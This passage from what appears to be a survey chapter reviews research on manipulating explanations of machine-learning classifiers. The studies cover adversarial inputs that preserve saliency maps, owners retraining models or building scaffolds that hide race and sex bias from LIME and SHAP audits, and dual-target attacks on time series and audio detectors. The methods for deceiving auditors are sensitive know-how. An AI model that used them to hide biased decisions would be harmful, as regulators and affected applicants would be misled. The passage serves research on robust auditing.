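*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) generalizes this example. Real data usually occupy a thin surface in the space of all possible inputs, just as the signals above lie on a single line. Under technical conditions, a function defined on that surface can be extended to the whole space with any slopes at right angles to the surface. Two classifiers can therefore agree on every genuine heartbeat and still have very different gradient maps. Even high accuracy on genuine recordings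 does not determine these slopes, which describe how a classifier's output changes as a doctored recording departs from real ones.

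## Experiments with images, tables and sound

Most of the evidence that people can manipulate explanations comes from experiments on other kinds of data than time series. Researchers started with photographs in 2017, moved on to tables of loan applicants and criminal defendants, and have recently tested sound. In some experiments an outsider alters the input, as in the heartbeat case, while in others the classifier's owner alters the classifier.

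### Images with the old label and a new map

Ghorbani and colleagues introduced attacks that change only the explanation. They took 512 photographs that their network had labelled correctly from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. For each photograph, they searched for a small change that would alter the attribution map as much as possible without changing the label. They tested three explainers: the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which passes the score for a label backwards through the network. In their main examples, no pixel changed by more than 8 brightness levels on a scale of 0 to 255.

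Even with random noise of that size, on average fewer than 30 percent of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000. But Ghorbani and colleagues observed that the maps largely kept their overall shape. The top 1,000 are only about 2 percent of the roughly 50,000 pixels in a photograph of this kind, so slight shifts among similar scores can replace most of them.

Deliberate attacks changed the map much more. One lowered the importance of the pixels that had ranked highest, and another moved the map's centre of mass as far as it could. Neither changed the label, and the network stayed about as confident as before. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three explainers to manipulate. A third attack made the map highlight a chosen region. In one example, the network still labelled a photograph "trailer truck", but the map highlighted a cloud above the truck. Because every image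 needs its own target region, this attack has no average success rate, and the evidence for it is a set of examples.

The same weakness affected influence functions, which explain a prediction by identifying the training examples that contributed most to it. Ghorbani and colleagues trained a network to tell roses from sunflowers and attacked 200 test images. On average, only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five. In one case, the network classified a sunflower correctly with more confidence than before the attack, but the explanation now pointed to pink and red roses.

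For 1,000 small photographs, they also measured the angle between the change that alters the map most and the change that alters the score most. The two directions were usually close to perpendicular. This fits the idea that the label and the map can change separately, but it is weak evidence, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly always close to perpendicular.

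Ghorbani and colleagues argue that the explainers worked correctly both before and after the attack, because a gradient map shows how sensitive the network is at one particular input, and that sensitivity had changed. But an auditor who wants to know what the network relies on for trucks in general gets little help from a map that is correct for one photograph and wrong for another that looks identical.

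### Images with a new label and the old map

In their main experiment with ADV², Zhang and colleagues tried to reproduce the map of the unaltered image, instead of the random shape described in the previous section. This is the closest image counterpart of the heartbeat case. They attacked 1,000 correctly labelled ImageNet photographs on each of two networks, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169, with a randomly chosen wrong label as the target for each photograph. The distances in the table are average differences between the attacked and original maps on ResNet, on a scale from 0 to 1.

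| Explainer | New label obtained, ResNet | New label obtained, DenseNet | Map distance after ADV² | Map distance after PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 100% | 100% | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| CAM | 100% | 100% | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| MASK | 98% | 96% | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| RTS | 100% | 100% | 0.01 | 0.22 |

PGD also obtained the new label every time, so preserving the map barely reduced the attacker's success in changing labels. The improvement over PGD was smallest in absolute terms for gradient saliency, mainly because PGD had changed that map least.

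Zhang and colleagues also converted each map into a highlighted region and measured its overlap with the original region by dividing the area the two share by the total area they cover. They counted a map as plausible if this ratio exceeded 0.5, a threshold borrowed from object detection. Two regions of equal size reach 0.5 when they share two thirds of their area. ADV² averaged more than 0.5 for all four explainers and more than 0.9 for RTS. On MASK it averaged 0.65, compared with 0.21 for PGD.

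These results cover the labels and the maps separately, so they do not show how many images both received the new label and kept a plausible map. The average overlaps do set a minimum, if a map counts as plausible at an overlap of 0.5 or more. Because overlap cannot exceed 1, an average of 0.9 means that at most one map in five can fall below 0.5, so for RTS at least 80 percent of the images must have met both conditions. For MASK, with an average of 0.65 and 2 percent of labels missed, the minimum is only 28 percent. The true rates are probably a good deal higher, since these minimums assume the worst possible spread of scores.

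In another test, the target map came from a photograph of a different class. The attack still produced the wrong label in every case, and the map resembled that of an unrelated object. ADV² also worked when it warped the image slightly instead of changing pixel values, although MASK resisted that version better than the other explainers.

Most of these images would fool nobody, since anyone can see that a photograph labelled "fire engine" shows a dog. Zhang and colleagues measured plausibility by similarity to the original map and did not test human viewers. Their skin cancer experiment is closer to a real danger, because few people can check the label by eye. They attacked a competition-winning model that sorts photographs of skin lesions into seven diseases, and the average overlap with the original maps exceeded 0.62 for every explainer. Vadillo and colleagues note that even a specialist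 could be vulnerable if they have already misjudged the image and the attacker makes the model confirm the mistake.

### Owners who manipulate their own models

A bank that wants approval for a lending model may benefit from an explanation that hides what the model does. Because the bank controls the model, it can mislead an auditor by altering the classifier, without changing any applications.

In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) showed that an owner can retrain a network to produce misleading maps for nearly any input. They mostly used ImageNet photographs and three well-known networks. Their explainers included layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an older relative of DeepLIFT, and Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to weight the features in a late layer and draws a coarse map. Retraining rewarded the network for correct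 labels and for maps that, for example, always highlighted the frame of the picture. On 10,000 test images, 82 to 97 percent of the Grad-CAM maps met the researchers' threshold for highlighting the frame, depending on the network. For LRP, the share was 83 to 88 percent on two networks but only 27 percent on the third, DenseNet121.

Making the maps wrong in a chosen way was harder. Heo and colleagues built pictures that contained both an elephant and a fire engine and tried to swap the two explanations. With LRP this worked about 95 percent of the time on VGG19, about a third of the time on ResNet50 and never on DenseNet121. Across all the manipulations, accuracy fell by 0.2 to 3.1 percentage points. A retrained network can have similar accuracy but get different images right, so the label is kept in a looser sense than in the attacks on single inputs.

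Heo and colleagues tested whether retraining had changed what the network relied on, which would make the new maps accurate. They disturbed parts of the images in order of importance and tracked how quickly the score for the label fell. When they followed the original map, the score fell almost identically in the original network and a retrained one. When they followed the manipulated map, the score fell more slowly than when they disturbed parts at random. The retrained network apparently still used the old regions, while its new map highlighted others. This flaw is more serious than that of the gradient maps in the attacks on inputs, which at least described the network correctly at the altered image.

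Their one example with a table used census data on income. LRP initially gave race and sex high importance. After retraining, LRP gave them almost none, and accuracy was essentially the same.

Tables allow a simpler deception, which works on explainers that query the model. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) studied two of the most common in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*. LIME makes many varied copies of a person's record, runs the model on them and fits a simple linear formula to the outputs. SHAP, in the version they used, replaces some of the entries with typical values and measures how the output changes. Both methods create records that no real person would have, such as a nineteen-year-old with the employment history of a fifty-year-old. A model can be built to detect many of these artificial records and apply a harmless rule to them, while still applying a biased rule to real people. Because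 the explainer relies on the artificial records, it describes the harmless rule quite accurately and misses the biased one.

Slack and colleagues tested this on data about 6,172 defendants in Florida (COMPAS), 1,994 American communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. Their biased rule used only race or sex. The harmless rule used one decoy feature, which was unrelated to race in the first two data sets. The table gives the share of explanations in which importance shifted away from race or sex, and the share of decisions on real records that still followed the biased rule.

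| Data | Explainer | Bias hidden | Decisions that follow the biased rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | LIME | 100% | 100% |
| COMPAS | SHAP | 84% | 91% |
| Communities | LIME | 100% | 100% |
| Communities | SHAP | 100% | 75% |
| German loans | LIME | 91% | 100% |
| German loans | SHAP | 85% | 80% |

LIME failed on both counts. In one COMPAS explanation, the weight of race went from −0.42 to zero, and the decoy took on the whole 0.42. The results for SHAP are less clear than the middle column suggests. On the communities data, the bias disappeared from every explanation, but a quarter of the decisions no longer followed the biased rule, which a coin toss would have matched half the time. Some of the bias missing from the explanations was therefore also missing from the decisions.

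SHAP also held up better when the harmless rule combined two decoys, which displaced race in only 67 to 71 percent of cases. Slack and colleagues attribute this to a completeness property like that of Integrated Gradients. SHAP's scores must add up to the difference between the prediction and an average prediction, so SHAP tends to spread them over several features. The deception depends on how well the model can detect artificial records. LIME became very vulnerable once the detector was reasonably accurate, but completely hiding race from SHAP required a very accurate one. *SHLIME* (2025) is a more recent attempt to prevent this attack.

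An owner can also use harmless-looking features that add nothing. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* gives a small example of the theorem from the previous section. A bank scores applicants with weights of 0.9 for gender and 0.1 for income, so a gradient map exposes the discrimination at once. Now the bank adds the tax each applicant paid, which is always 0.4 times income. The quantity

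$$0.4 \times \text{income} - \text{tax}$$

is zero for every real applicant, so the bank can add 1,000 times that quantity to the score without changing a single decision. The weights become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for tax, and gender looks irrelevant. An auditor could still catch this one. For an applicant with an income of 1 and tax of 0.4, the two financial contributions are 400.1 and −400, which together leave the original 0.1. But many maps show only the size of each contribution, and in a neural network the cancelling terms don't sit side by side.

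The paper then describes image networks trained to imitate an original network while producing explanation maps that showed the number 42. On three standard image collections, the maps scored around 0.8 for similarity to that target, where 1 is a perfect match, and accuracy changed by about 0.2 percent. Three gradient-based explainers produced misleading explanations for the same manipulated network.

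Some later manipulations combine a dishonest model with an altered input. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021), the owner trains a model so that the explainer's advice to rejected applicants appears to require equally large changes from men and women when an auditor checks it. If the owner then makes a small edit to a man's record, in one example changing his age by half a year, the same explainer gives him a much smaller set of changes that would get him approved. On loan and crime data, the required changes became 2 to 20 times smaller.

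*The Unseen Hand* (Khan and Khan, 2026) leaves the model unchanged and reassigns its scores among people after it has run. On data about diabetes patients, the SHAP value for the protected feature, gender, then drops to about zero. Because individuals receive different scores, the predictions change along with the explanation, and the near-zero value may accurately describe the scores people end up with. Reassigning the scores did not reliably make the results look fairer. The gap between the groups' rates of positive predictions shrank on the diabetes data, from 0.47 to almost zero in the most favourable setting. On the German loan data, the gap started at −0.06 and moved further from zero in five of six settings.

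An owner can even leave the model and its scores untouched and publish a separate, simpler set of rules that imitates the decisions and looks fair. *Fairwashing* (2019) introduced this risk to machine learning and named it. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey of more than 300 publications, conclude from this literature that no explainer applied to a finished model can certify that the model's reasoning is fair. They cite the theorem about cancelling features as proof that such explainers can't reliably tell fair models from unfair ones. The theorem doesn't support so broad a claim, because it covers only three explainers based on gradients or LRP and assumes that real data fill only a thin part of the input space. The paper containing the theorem also proposes a modified explainer that is harder to fool.

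None of these owner-side studies tested a time series classifier, but a dishonest owner could in principle train one to recognise the unnatural signals that perturbation methods create. The more realistic signals of TimeX++ should be harder to recognise, but this is an untested guess.

### Sound

A recording is a time series, but most sound classifiers first turn it into a spectrogram, a picture of how much energy the sound has at each pitch and moment. The attribution map is therefore also a picture. *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models* (Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski, 2026) reports attacks on such maps for three detectors of AI-generated music, using 100 recordings and two explainers, Grad-CAM and LRP. As in the first image experiments, the aim was to displace the map while keeping the label, so that a correct label would come with misleading reasons.

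Their own attack is designed to make its changes hard to hear. A loud sound masks quieter ones close to it in pitch, so the attack estimates how much noise each part of the recording can mask and penalises any noise above that level. They compared it with X-Shift, an attack adapted from models that combine images and text, and with a version of PGD aimed at the map instead of the label. Several programs then estimated the sound quality of the altered recordings. The table shows median scores from two of them, ViSQOL (1 to 5) and PEAQ (−4 to 0). Higher is better on both.

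| Detector | ViSQOL, masking attack | ViSQOL, X-Shift | ViSQOL, PGD | PEAQ, masking attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AST | 4.64 | 4.46 | 3.80 | −2.00 |
| SpecTTTra | 4.15 | 4.48 | 3.79 | −2.55 |
| VGGish | 4.89 | 4.31 | 3.86 | −0.41 |

The ViSQOL scores support the claim that the changes are hard to hear, at least for AST and VGGish, but the PEAQ scores do not. A PEAQ score of −1 is usually read as an audible difference and −2 as a slightly annoying one, so only the recordings altered to attack VGGish come close to sounding unchanged. A listening test would have been the way to resolve the conflict between the scores, but Kitłowski and colleagues did not run one.

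The size of the effect on the maps is also hard to judge. Kitłowski and colleagues rank nine pairs of detector and attack by a single score that combines how far the map moved, whether the label stayed the same, and how good the recording still sounded. AST was the most vulnerable detector, with a mean rank of 3.00, and SpecTTTra the most resistant, with 7.83. A ranking can't show whether the shifts were all large or all small, and the paper doesn't tabulate the shifts themselves or the share of labels that survived. SpecTTTra's good rank may also partly reflect sound quality, since the masking attack damaged its recordings most and poor quality lowers the score. Average maps do show the highlighted areas spreading out after the attacks, so the displacement is real.

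*On the Veracity of Local, Model-agnostic Explanations in Audio Classification* (Praher, Prinz and colleagues, 2021) tests whether an unmanipulated explainer identifies the tampering when a recording has been altered to change its predicted label. The researchers used a network that detects whether a music excerpt contains singing. They altered excerpts of about 1.6 seconds from 16 test songs until the label flipped, then used LIME to explain the new label. They did not attack LIME itself, so the experiment tests its faithfulness rather than its resistance to manipulation.

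LIME did well when the tampering was crude. Praher and colleagues drew shapes on spectrograms until the network classified them as singing, and LIME highlighted the drawings. It did much worse with subtle changes. For these, the researchers divided each spectrogram into 20 segments and kept only the alterations in the three that LIME ranked highest. If LIME had found the cause, those alterations should have been enough to flip the label again, but they did so in only 21 to 53 percent of cases. Picking segments by the size of the alteration usually worked better, though a real auditor wouldn't know that size.

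A stricter test used only excerpts for which altering a single segment was enough to flip the label. LIME picked out that segment less than half the time. LIME also gives a score for how well its simple formula fits the network, but this score was nearly as high when LIME picked the wrong segment as when it picked the right one, so an auditor could not have used it to tell the two cases apart.

Praher and colleagues treat the altered segment as the correct explanation, which is debatable. Suppose the network labels an excerpt "singing" when its score exceeds 0.51. A guitar solo brings the score to 0.45, and a doctored segment adds another 0.10. The doctored segment pushes the score over the threshold, but the guitar contributes more to the total, so an accurate explainer could reasonably rank the guitar first. Some of LIME's apparent misses may be accurate explanations of this kind, but they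 would still fail to reveal the tampering to an auditor.

### What carries over to other signals

These attacks do not depend on images. An attacker who can compute gradients can search for a change to the input that alters the label, the explanation map or both, whether the values are pixels or millivolts. A model's owner can exploit any explainer that sends the model artificial inputs, provided the model can distinguish them from real ones. The ADV² results also give some reason to worry about TimeX and TimeX++, because RTS is the tested explainer most similar to them and the attack preserved its maps best.

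The success rates don't transfer so easily. Part of the reason is size. An ImageNet photograph has about 150,000 values when one counts its three colours, an activity recording 10,200 and a heartbeat 360. Ghorbani and colleagues found that small photographs, with 3,072 values, were harder to attack than large ones, and offered a calculation to explain it. For a model that applies a curved function $g$ to a weighted sum of the inputs, moving every value by $\epsilon$ in the worst direction changes the importance of each one, relative to its old importance, by

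$$\epsilon\,\|w\|_1\,\frac{g''(w^\top x)}{g'(w^\top x)}$$

Here $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. If the weights are equal and their vector has a fixed length, this sum grows with the square root of the number of inputs, so it would be about 20 times smaller for a heartbeat than for a large photograph. But the formula changes every score in the map by the same proportion, so a map rescaled to a fixed total, as theirs were, would not change at all. The calculation therefore doesn't explain why the scores change relative to one another. The two sets of photographs also went through different networks. Short signals probably give an attacker less room, but this evidence can't show how much less.

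The budgets also differ. Eight brightness levels are about 3 percent of the scale, while the dual-target study on time series let each value move by 10 percent of the signal's range. The signal affects how visible either change is. Kitłowski and colleagues found that dense rock and electronic music was easier to attack than sparse classical and acoustic pieces, apparently because busy sound can mask more noise. This result may not carry over to heartbeats, which also have long quiet stretches, because it depends on a limit based on human hearing. An attack that limits only the size of each change can add noise throughout the quiet stretches. A cardiologist might then notice the noise on the trace, but software that reads only the label and the map would not detect it.

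## Experiments with time series classifiers

Researchers knew that small changes to a signal could fool a time series classifier well before anyone checked how such changes affected the explanation. The early attacks were meant to change only the predicted label. Their designers also wanted the altered signals to go unnoticed, but they judged this from the signals themselves, not from attribution maps.

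### Attacks on the label alone

In the 2023 conference paper *Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Time Series Classification*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues considered an attacker who sees only a classifier's outputs. One of their examples is a lending platform that judges applicants by their transaction history. An applicant can't inspect the classifier, but can alter some recent transactions and see whether the decision changes. Their attack, BlackTreeS, uses such queries to find the moments in a signal that most affect the label, and alters only those.

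Altering few moments helps the attacker get past a common kind of detector, an autoencoder. This is a network that learns to compress ordinary signals and rebuild them. It rebuilds unfamiliar signals badly, so a large rebuilding error raises an alarm. Ding and colleagues argue that the alarm depends mainly on the overall size of the change, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If an attacker spreads a fixed overall size $r$ evenly over $n$ values, each value can move by $r/\sqrt{n}$. Restricting the attack to one fiftieth of the values therefore lets each of them move about seven times as far. (Ding and colleagues put the gain at fifty, which would be right only if the detector added up the changes without squaring them.)

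The experiments tested the attack on UWave, a dataset of hand gesture recordings. Each recording has three channels and 315 time steps, and shows one of eight gestures. The table gives averages over five classifiers.

| Attack | What the attacker knows | Chosen label obtained | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | Everything about the classifier | 41.6% | 59.8% |
| AutoZOOM, from image research | Outputs only | 52.3% | 91.8% |
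| BlackTreeS | Outputs only | 57.5% | 14.3% |
| BlackTreeS with random moments | Outputs only | 27.5% | 49.8% |

The low detection rate is the main achievement. BlackTreeS fooled a convolutional network every time, but it fooled two recurrent networks, which read a signal step by step, only about a quarter of the time. The test set had only 88 signals, so the improvement over the best earlier black-box methods on one recurrent network, from 19.3 to 27.3 percent, amounts to seven signals. Oddly, PGD, which uses exact gradients, did worse than attacks that have to estimate them, so Ding and colleagues probably did not use PGD as effectively as they could have.

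Gu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) returned to the white-box setting in *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification with Local Perturbations* and tried to make the changes hard to see. Their attack, SFAttack, concentrates on a shapelet, the stretch of signal that best separates one class from the others. It also removes the slow components of the change because, they argue, people notice a shift in level more readily than a fast jitter. *TSFool* (2022) had already aimed for hard-to-see changes in attacks on recurrent networks.

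Gu and colleagues tested three classifiers on heartbeats, hand gestures and speech sounds. SFAttack produced a wrong label about 83 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for PGD, and they report that its changes were about 17 percent smaller. Any wrong label counted as a success, which is easier than producing a particular one. The choice of stretch affected the size of the changes more than the success rate. In a test on heartbeats, a version that used random stretches of the same length succeeded 81.9 percent of the time, compared with 82.6 percent for the original, but its changes were 15 percent larger. Nobody looked at the signals as part of the test, so the claim that the changes are hard to see rests on measurements of their size, shape and slow components.

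Neither Ding and colleagues nor Gu and colleagues ran an explainer on the altered signals, and the outcome would have been hard to predict. An attack that leaves most of the signal unchanged might leave most of the map unchanged too, but it alters the important moments, which a good map highlights.

### Signals with a known answer

Wang and colleagues presented their dual-target attack, TSEF (Time Series Explanation Fooler), at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. They describe their work as the first assessment of how well time series explainers withstand attacks. They used six data sets, three of which they generated so that they would know which part of each signal determines its label.

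LowVar is the easiest dataset to picture. Each sample consists of two noisy, wandering traces of 200 time steps. Somewhere in one of them, a short stretch stays close to a fixed level, either 1.5 or −1.5. The label depends on which trace contains this quiet stretch and on its level, so there are four labels. The surrounding noise reaches similar values, so the stretch does not stand out by its height.

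SeqComb hides two short trends, each 10 to 20 time steps long, in the same kind of noise. The four labels are for signals in which both trends rise, both fall, one rises and the other falls, or there is no trend. A classifier that finds only one trend cannot reliably determine the label. SeqComb-UV has a single channel, while in SeqComb-MV each trend appears on a randomly chosen one of four channels.

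The other three data sets are real. The ECG set has 92,511 heartbeats from 47 people, and the QRS complex is the reference for the two kinds of bundle branch block. PAM has 5,333 recordings from wearable sensors on eight people, and its eight labels are activities such as walking and sitting. Epilepsy has one-second brain recordings with and without seizures. The attacks on the classifier seldom produced the target label on this set. PAM and Epilepsy have no annotated regions, so their reference is the top tenth of the explanation map for the unaltered signal.

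For each signal, Wang and colleagues picked one of the other labels at random as the target. On Epilepsy, they only tried to turn seizures into non-seizures. The attacker had white-box access and could change the signal by up to 10 percent of its range. TSEF changes only a few connected stretches of the signal, strengthening some frequencies and weakening others.

On LowVar, the attacker's budget is too small to turn a signal into a real member of another class. Raising the quiet stretch from −1.5 to 1.5 means moving each of its values by 3, which the budget would allow only if the signal had a range of 30. The background noise has a much smaller range. So when the classifier outputs the new label, that label is wrong under the rule that generated the data.

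Whether the old map fits the new label depends on which label the attacker targets. On LowVar, if the target is the label for the same trace with the opposite level, a map of the low-variance stretch fits both labels. Wang and colleagues illustrate an example of this type. The other two possible targets place the low-variance stretch on the other trace, so an unchanged map contradicts the new label. On SeqComb, a map that marks two trends fits any of the three labels that involve trends.

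### A new label with the old explanation

Wang and colleagues compared TSEF with PGD and with ADV², the dual-target attack from image research. They adapted ADV² to time series and used the same measure of distance between maps as in TSEF. Unlike TSEF, ADV² is allowed to alter the whole signal. The results below are for the transformer classifier with TimeX++ as the explainer.

| Data | Attack | Attack success rate | AUPRC |
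|---|---|---|---|
| LowVar | PGD | 0.846 | 0.258 |
| LowVar | ADV² | 0.795 | 0.617 |
| LowVar | TSEF | 0.848 | 0.845 |
| SeqComb-MV | ADV² | 0.735 | 0.630 |
| SeqComb-MV | TSEF | 0.789 | 0.661 |
| ECG | ADV² | 0.935 | 0.705 |
| ECG | TSEF | 0.951 | 0.713 |
| PAM | PGD | 0.597 | 0.696 |
| PAM | ADV² | 0.585 | 0.820 |
| PAM | TSEF | 0.614 | 0.876 |

The results are clearest on LowVar. PGD and TSEF obtained the chosen label equally often, but PGD scattered the explanation map while TSEF kept it concentrated on the quiet stretch. An alarm triggered by drift would have a good chance of catching PGD here but would be much less likely to catch TSEF. In the illustrated example, all three explainers' maps stay on the stretch after TSEF but break into fragments across the whole signal after PGD.

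TSEF's advantage is smaller on the other data sets. On SeqComb-MV, it reached an AUPRC of 0.661, clearly above the 0.484 of PGD, which ignores the map, but ADV² achieved most of that gain. On heartbeats, the two dual-target attacks differ by only 0.008, although ADV² was designed for photographs and TSEF for time series. This weakens the case for TSEF as a special technique but strengthens the broader finding, since two quite different attacks could both change a heartbeat's label and keep the map on the QRS complex.

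When Liu and colleagues tested TimeX++ on unattacked heartbeats, its maps scored 0.66 against the QRS complex. After the TSEF attack, they scored 0.713. The two groups trained their networks separately, so the difference could be an accident of training. But an attacker with an annotated reference can aim for the region that experts expect instead of copying the original map, so the manipulated map may look more convincing than the original.

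PAM is the hardest of these four data sets for changing labels. All three attacks failed on about 40 percent of the signals, so the difficulty is reaching the chosen activity rather than preserving the map. The explanations were already fairly stable. Even with PGD, the AUPRC was 0.696, compared with about 0.10 for a map with equal scores everywhere.

That result fits poorly with the high-dimensional paradox, the prediction from Theorem 4.1 that an attack on the label scatters more attribution as signals get larger. PGD's AUPRC rose with signal size, from 0.258 on LowVar (400 values per signal) to 0.484 on SeqComb-MV (800) and 0.696 on PAM (10,200). Given the paradox, one might expect it to fall. The data sets differ in much besides size, and more attribution outside the reference region need not lower the AUPRC. Still, these figures give no evidence that a drift alarm catches ordinary attacks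 better on larger signals.

The reference on LowVar is the annotated stretch, while on PAM it comes from the clean map, and this difference could distort the comparison. Wang and colleagues repeated the LowVar test with the clean map as the reference, and the results changed little. PGD scored 0.254, ADV² 0.625 and TSEF 0.834, with success rates between 0.86 and 0.88. So TSEF could deceive both an auditor who knows where the quiet stretch is and one who only compares the maps from before and after the attack.

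AUPRC would not change if an attack lowered all the scores in a map but kept their order. Wang and colleagues also report AUP and AUR, which average precision and recall over all thresholds between 0 and 1 and therefore depend on the size of the scores. In the LowVar test with the clean map as reference, AUP rose from 0.19 under PGD to 0.69 under TSEF, and AUR from 0.32 to 0.77, so TSEF preserved more than the order of the scores. On SeqComb-MV, ADV² had a slightly higher AUP than TSEF (0.645 against 0.641), another sign that the two are close there.

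Wang and colleagues also tested BlackTreeS and SFAttack, after adapting both to aim at a chosen label. On SeqComb-MV with TimeX as the explainer, BlackTreeS produced the chosen label in 76 percent of cases with an AUPRC of 0.164, SFAttack in 69 percent with 0.149, and PGD in 73 percent with 0.154. BlackTreeS and SFAttack both concentrate their changes on important moments, but this evidently did not preserve the explanation in this test, so an attacker who wants to keep the explanation seems to need to aim for that specifically.

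### Other explainers

With Integrated Gradients, TSEF's AUPRC on SeqComb-MV was 0.334, about half its value with TimeX++. On LowVar it was 0.545, compared with 0.845 with TimeX++. The success rates hardly differed between the two explainers. Wang and colleagues conclude that Integrated Gradients is harder to control, and attribute this to its averaging gradients along a path and depending on a baseline.

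A low AUPRC after an attack could also reflect a map that was already poor before it. The annotated region is the reference in both data sets, and Integrated Gradients may not highlight that region well even without an attack, as Liu and colleagues found on heartbeats.

PAM avoids this problem because the reference there is each explainer's own clean map. With TimeX++, PGD's AUPRC is 0.304 below a perfect 1, and TSEF, a dual-target attack, avoids 0.180 of that loss.

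| Explainer on PAM | AUPRC, PGD | AUPRC, ADV² | AUPRC, TSEF | Share of PGD's shortfall that TSEF makes up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeX++ | 0.696 | 0.820 | 0.876 | 59% |
| TimeX | 0.563 | 0.743 | 0.836 | 62% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.646 | 0.681 | 0.713 | 19% |

Integrated Gradients seems harder to manipulate than TimeX and TimeX++, and its poor agreement with the annotations only partly accounts for this. A likely reason is that its map comes from the classifier itself, while TimeX and TimeX++ use a separate mask generator. An attacker can hold the mask steady while changing the classifier's output.

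This doesn't make Integrated Gradients the safer choice for an auditor, because PGD disturbed its map about as much as it did the others, and TSEF still improved on PGD in every comparison above. A map that is hard to steer but matches the true region poorly in ordinary use would also give the auditor little to check against.

TimeX falls between the two on heartbeats. Its AUPRC was 0.419 under TSEF, compared with 0.320 under PGD, and TSEF obtained the chosen label 94 percent of the time. TimeX++ matches the QRS complex better in normal use, and it also did so when that was the attacker's goal.

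### Other classifiers

All of these results come from one type of classifier. Wang and colleagues repeated the artificial tests with TimeX++ on a convolutional network and on TimesFM 2.5, a large model that its developers first trained to forecast time series.

| Data | Classifier | Success rate, TSEF | AUPRC, PGD | AUPRC, ADV² | AUPRC, TSEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LowVar | TimesFM 2.5 | 0.999 | 0.502 | 0.776 | 0.795 |
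| LowVar | Convolutional | 0.992 | 0.184 | 0.458 | 0.584 |
| SeqComb-UV | TimesFM 2.5 | 0.787 | 0.273 | 0.283 | 0.326 |
| SeqComb-UV | Convolutional | 0.532 | 0.157 | 0.170 | 0.203 |
| SeqComb-MV | TimesFM 2.5 | 0.802 | 0.085 | 0.100 | 0.115 |
| SeqComb-MV | Convolutional | 0.521 | 0.429 | 0.477 | 0.533 |

TSEF has the highest AUPRC in every row, and Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the weakness is not specific to their transformer. The order of the attacks is consistent, but an attack can rank first and still produce an unconvincing map.

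The two trends in a SeqComb signal cover 20 to 40 values, which is 10 to 20 percent of a SeqComb-UV signal. A map with equal scores everywhere would therefore get an AUPRC between 0.10 and 0.20, and the convolutional network's 0.203 is barely above that range. On SeqComb-MV the trends cover only 2.5 to 5 percent of the values, so TimesFM's 0.115 is well above the baseline but still very low. An auditor who knew where the trends were would find most of the highlighting in the wrong place.

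The low scores could mean that the attack failed to steer the map or that TimeX++ could not find the trends even without an attack. Scores for unattacked signals would settle this, but Wang and colleagues don't list them alongside these results. LowVar is the only data set on which TSEF scored above 0.5 with all three classifiers. For SeqComb, it is safer to conclude that an attacker can usually change the label, and that the quality of the accompanying map depends heavily on which classifier and explainer are paired.

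The label was no harder to change in the larger model, TimesFM. On LowVar, TimesFM assigned the attacker's chosen label to practically every attacked signal, while the transformer did so for 85 percent. PGD was equally successful against TimesFM, so the extra vulnerability is unrelated to explanations.

### What each part of the attack contributes

TSEF selects stretches of the signal and alters their frequency content. Wang and colleagues removed each of these steps in turn. Without the selection step, the attack alters the frequency content of the whole signal. If the frequency step is removed instead, the attack changes individual values within the selected stretches, as PGD does. Each cell in the table gives the attack success rate followed by the AUPRC.

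| Version | LowVar, TimeX++ | LowVar, Integrated Gradients | SeqComb-MV, Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete attack | 0.848, 0.845 | 0.852, 0.545 | 0.781, 0.334 |
| Whole signal | 0.754, 0.796 | 0.739, 0.533 | 0.544, 0.247 |
| No frequency changes | 0.657, 0.785 | 0.683, 0.411 | 0.660, 0.253 |

Both parts help, but not quite in the way the theory suggests. Wang and colleagues restricted the attack to a few stretches of the signal to keep the explanation map from scattering. On LowVar, however, the version that alters the whole signal lost little alignment. With TimeX++, its AUPRC was still 0.796, well above the 0.617 of ADV². But it changed the prediction less often, as it also did on SeqComb-MV with TimeX++, where the success rate dropped from 0.789 to 0.491.

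Theorem 4.1 does not cover these versions, because all of them take the map into account. Such an attack can apparently preserve the map even when it alters the whole signal, but it then changes the label less often. Concentrating the changes on a few stretches of the signal makes it easier to preserve the map and change the label together.

Wang and colleagues say that removing the choice of stretches causes the largest drop in success. This is true on SeqComb-MV, but on LowVar removing the frequency changes causes a larger drop. The patterns in the data may explain the difference. The pattern in LowVar is a quiet stretch at a steady level, which differs from its surroundings in frequency content, so an attack that changes frequencies suits it. If so, the best form of attack depends on which patterns the classifier detects, and a defence that blocks one form would still allow others.

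### The price of keeping the explanation

Wang and colleagues varied the weight that TSEF gives to the chosen label and held the weight on the reference map fixed. On both LowVar and SeqComb-MV, increasing the label's weight made the attack produce the chosen label more often but match the reference map less closely. They call this an inherent trade-off, which agrees with Zhang and colleagues' argument that the two aims conflict.

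On SeqComb-MV, increasing the weight on the label a hundredfold reduced the AUPRC by only about 0.01, so an attacker can prioritize the label there with almost no loss in the map. The trade-off was stronger on LowVar, where an attacker would have to decide whether an audit is strict enough to justify missing some target labels.

Curves like these describe one attack, and a stronger one could improve on both aims at once. The comparison with PGD has a similar limit. TSEF matched or exceeded PGD's success rate in most of the tests, even though it also had to keep the map. The trade-off implies that keeping the map lowers the success rate, so PGD is probably not the best available attack on these labels. BlackTreeS, for example, beat it on SeqComb-MV with TimeX. Measuring how much the success rate falls would require comparing TSEF with the strongest attack that ignores the explanation, which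 Wang and colleagues say they were not trying to find.

### Later work

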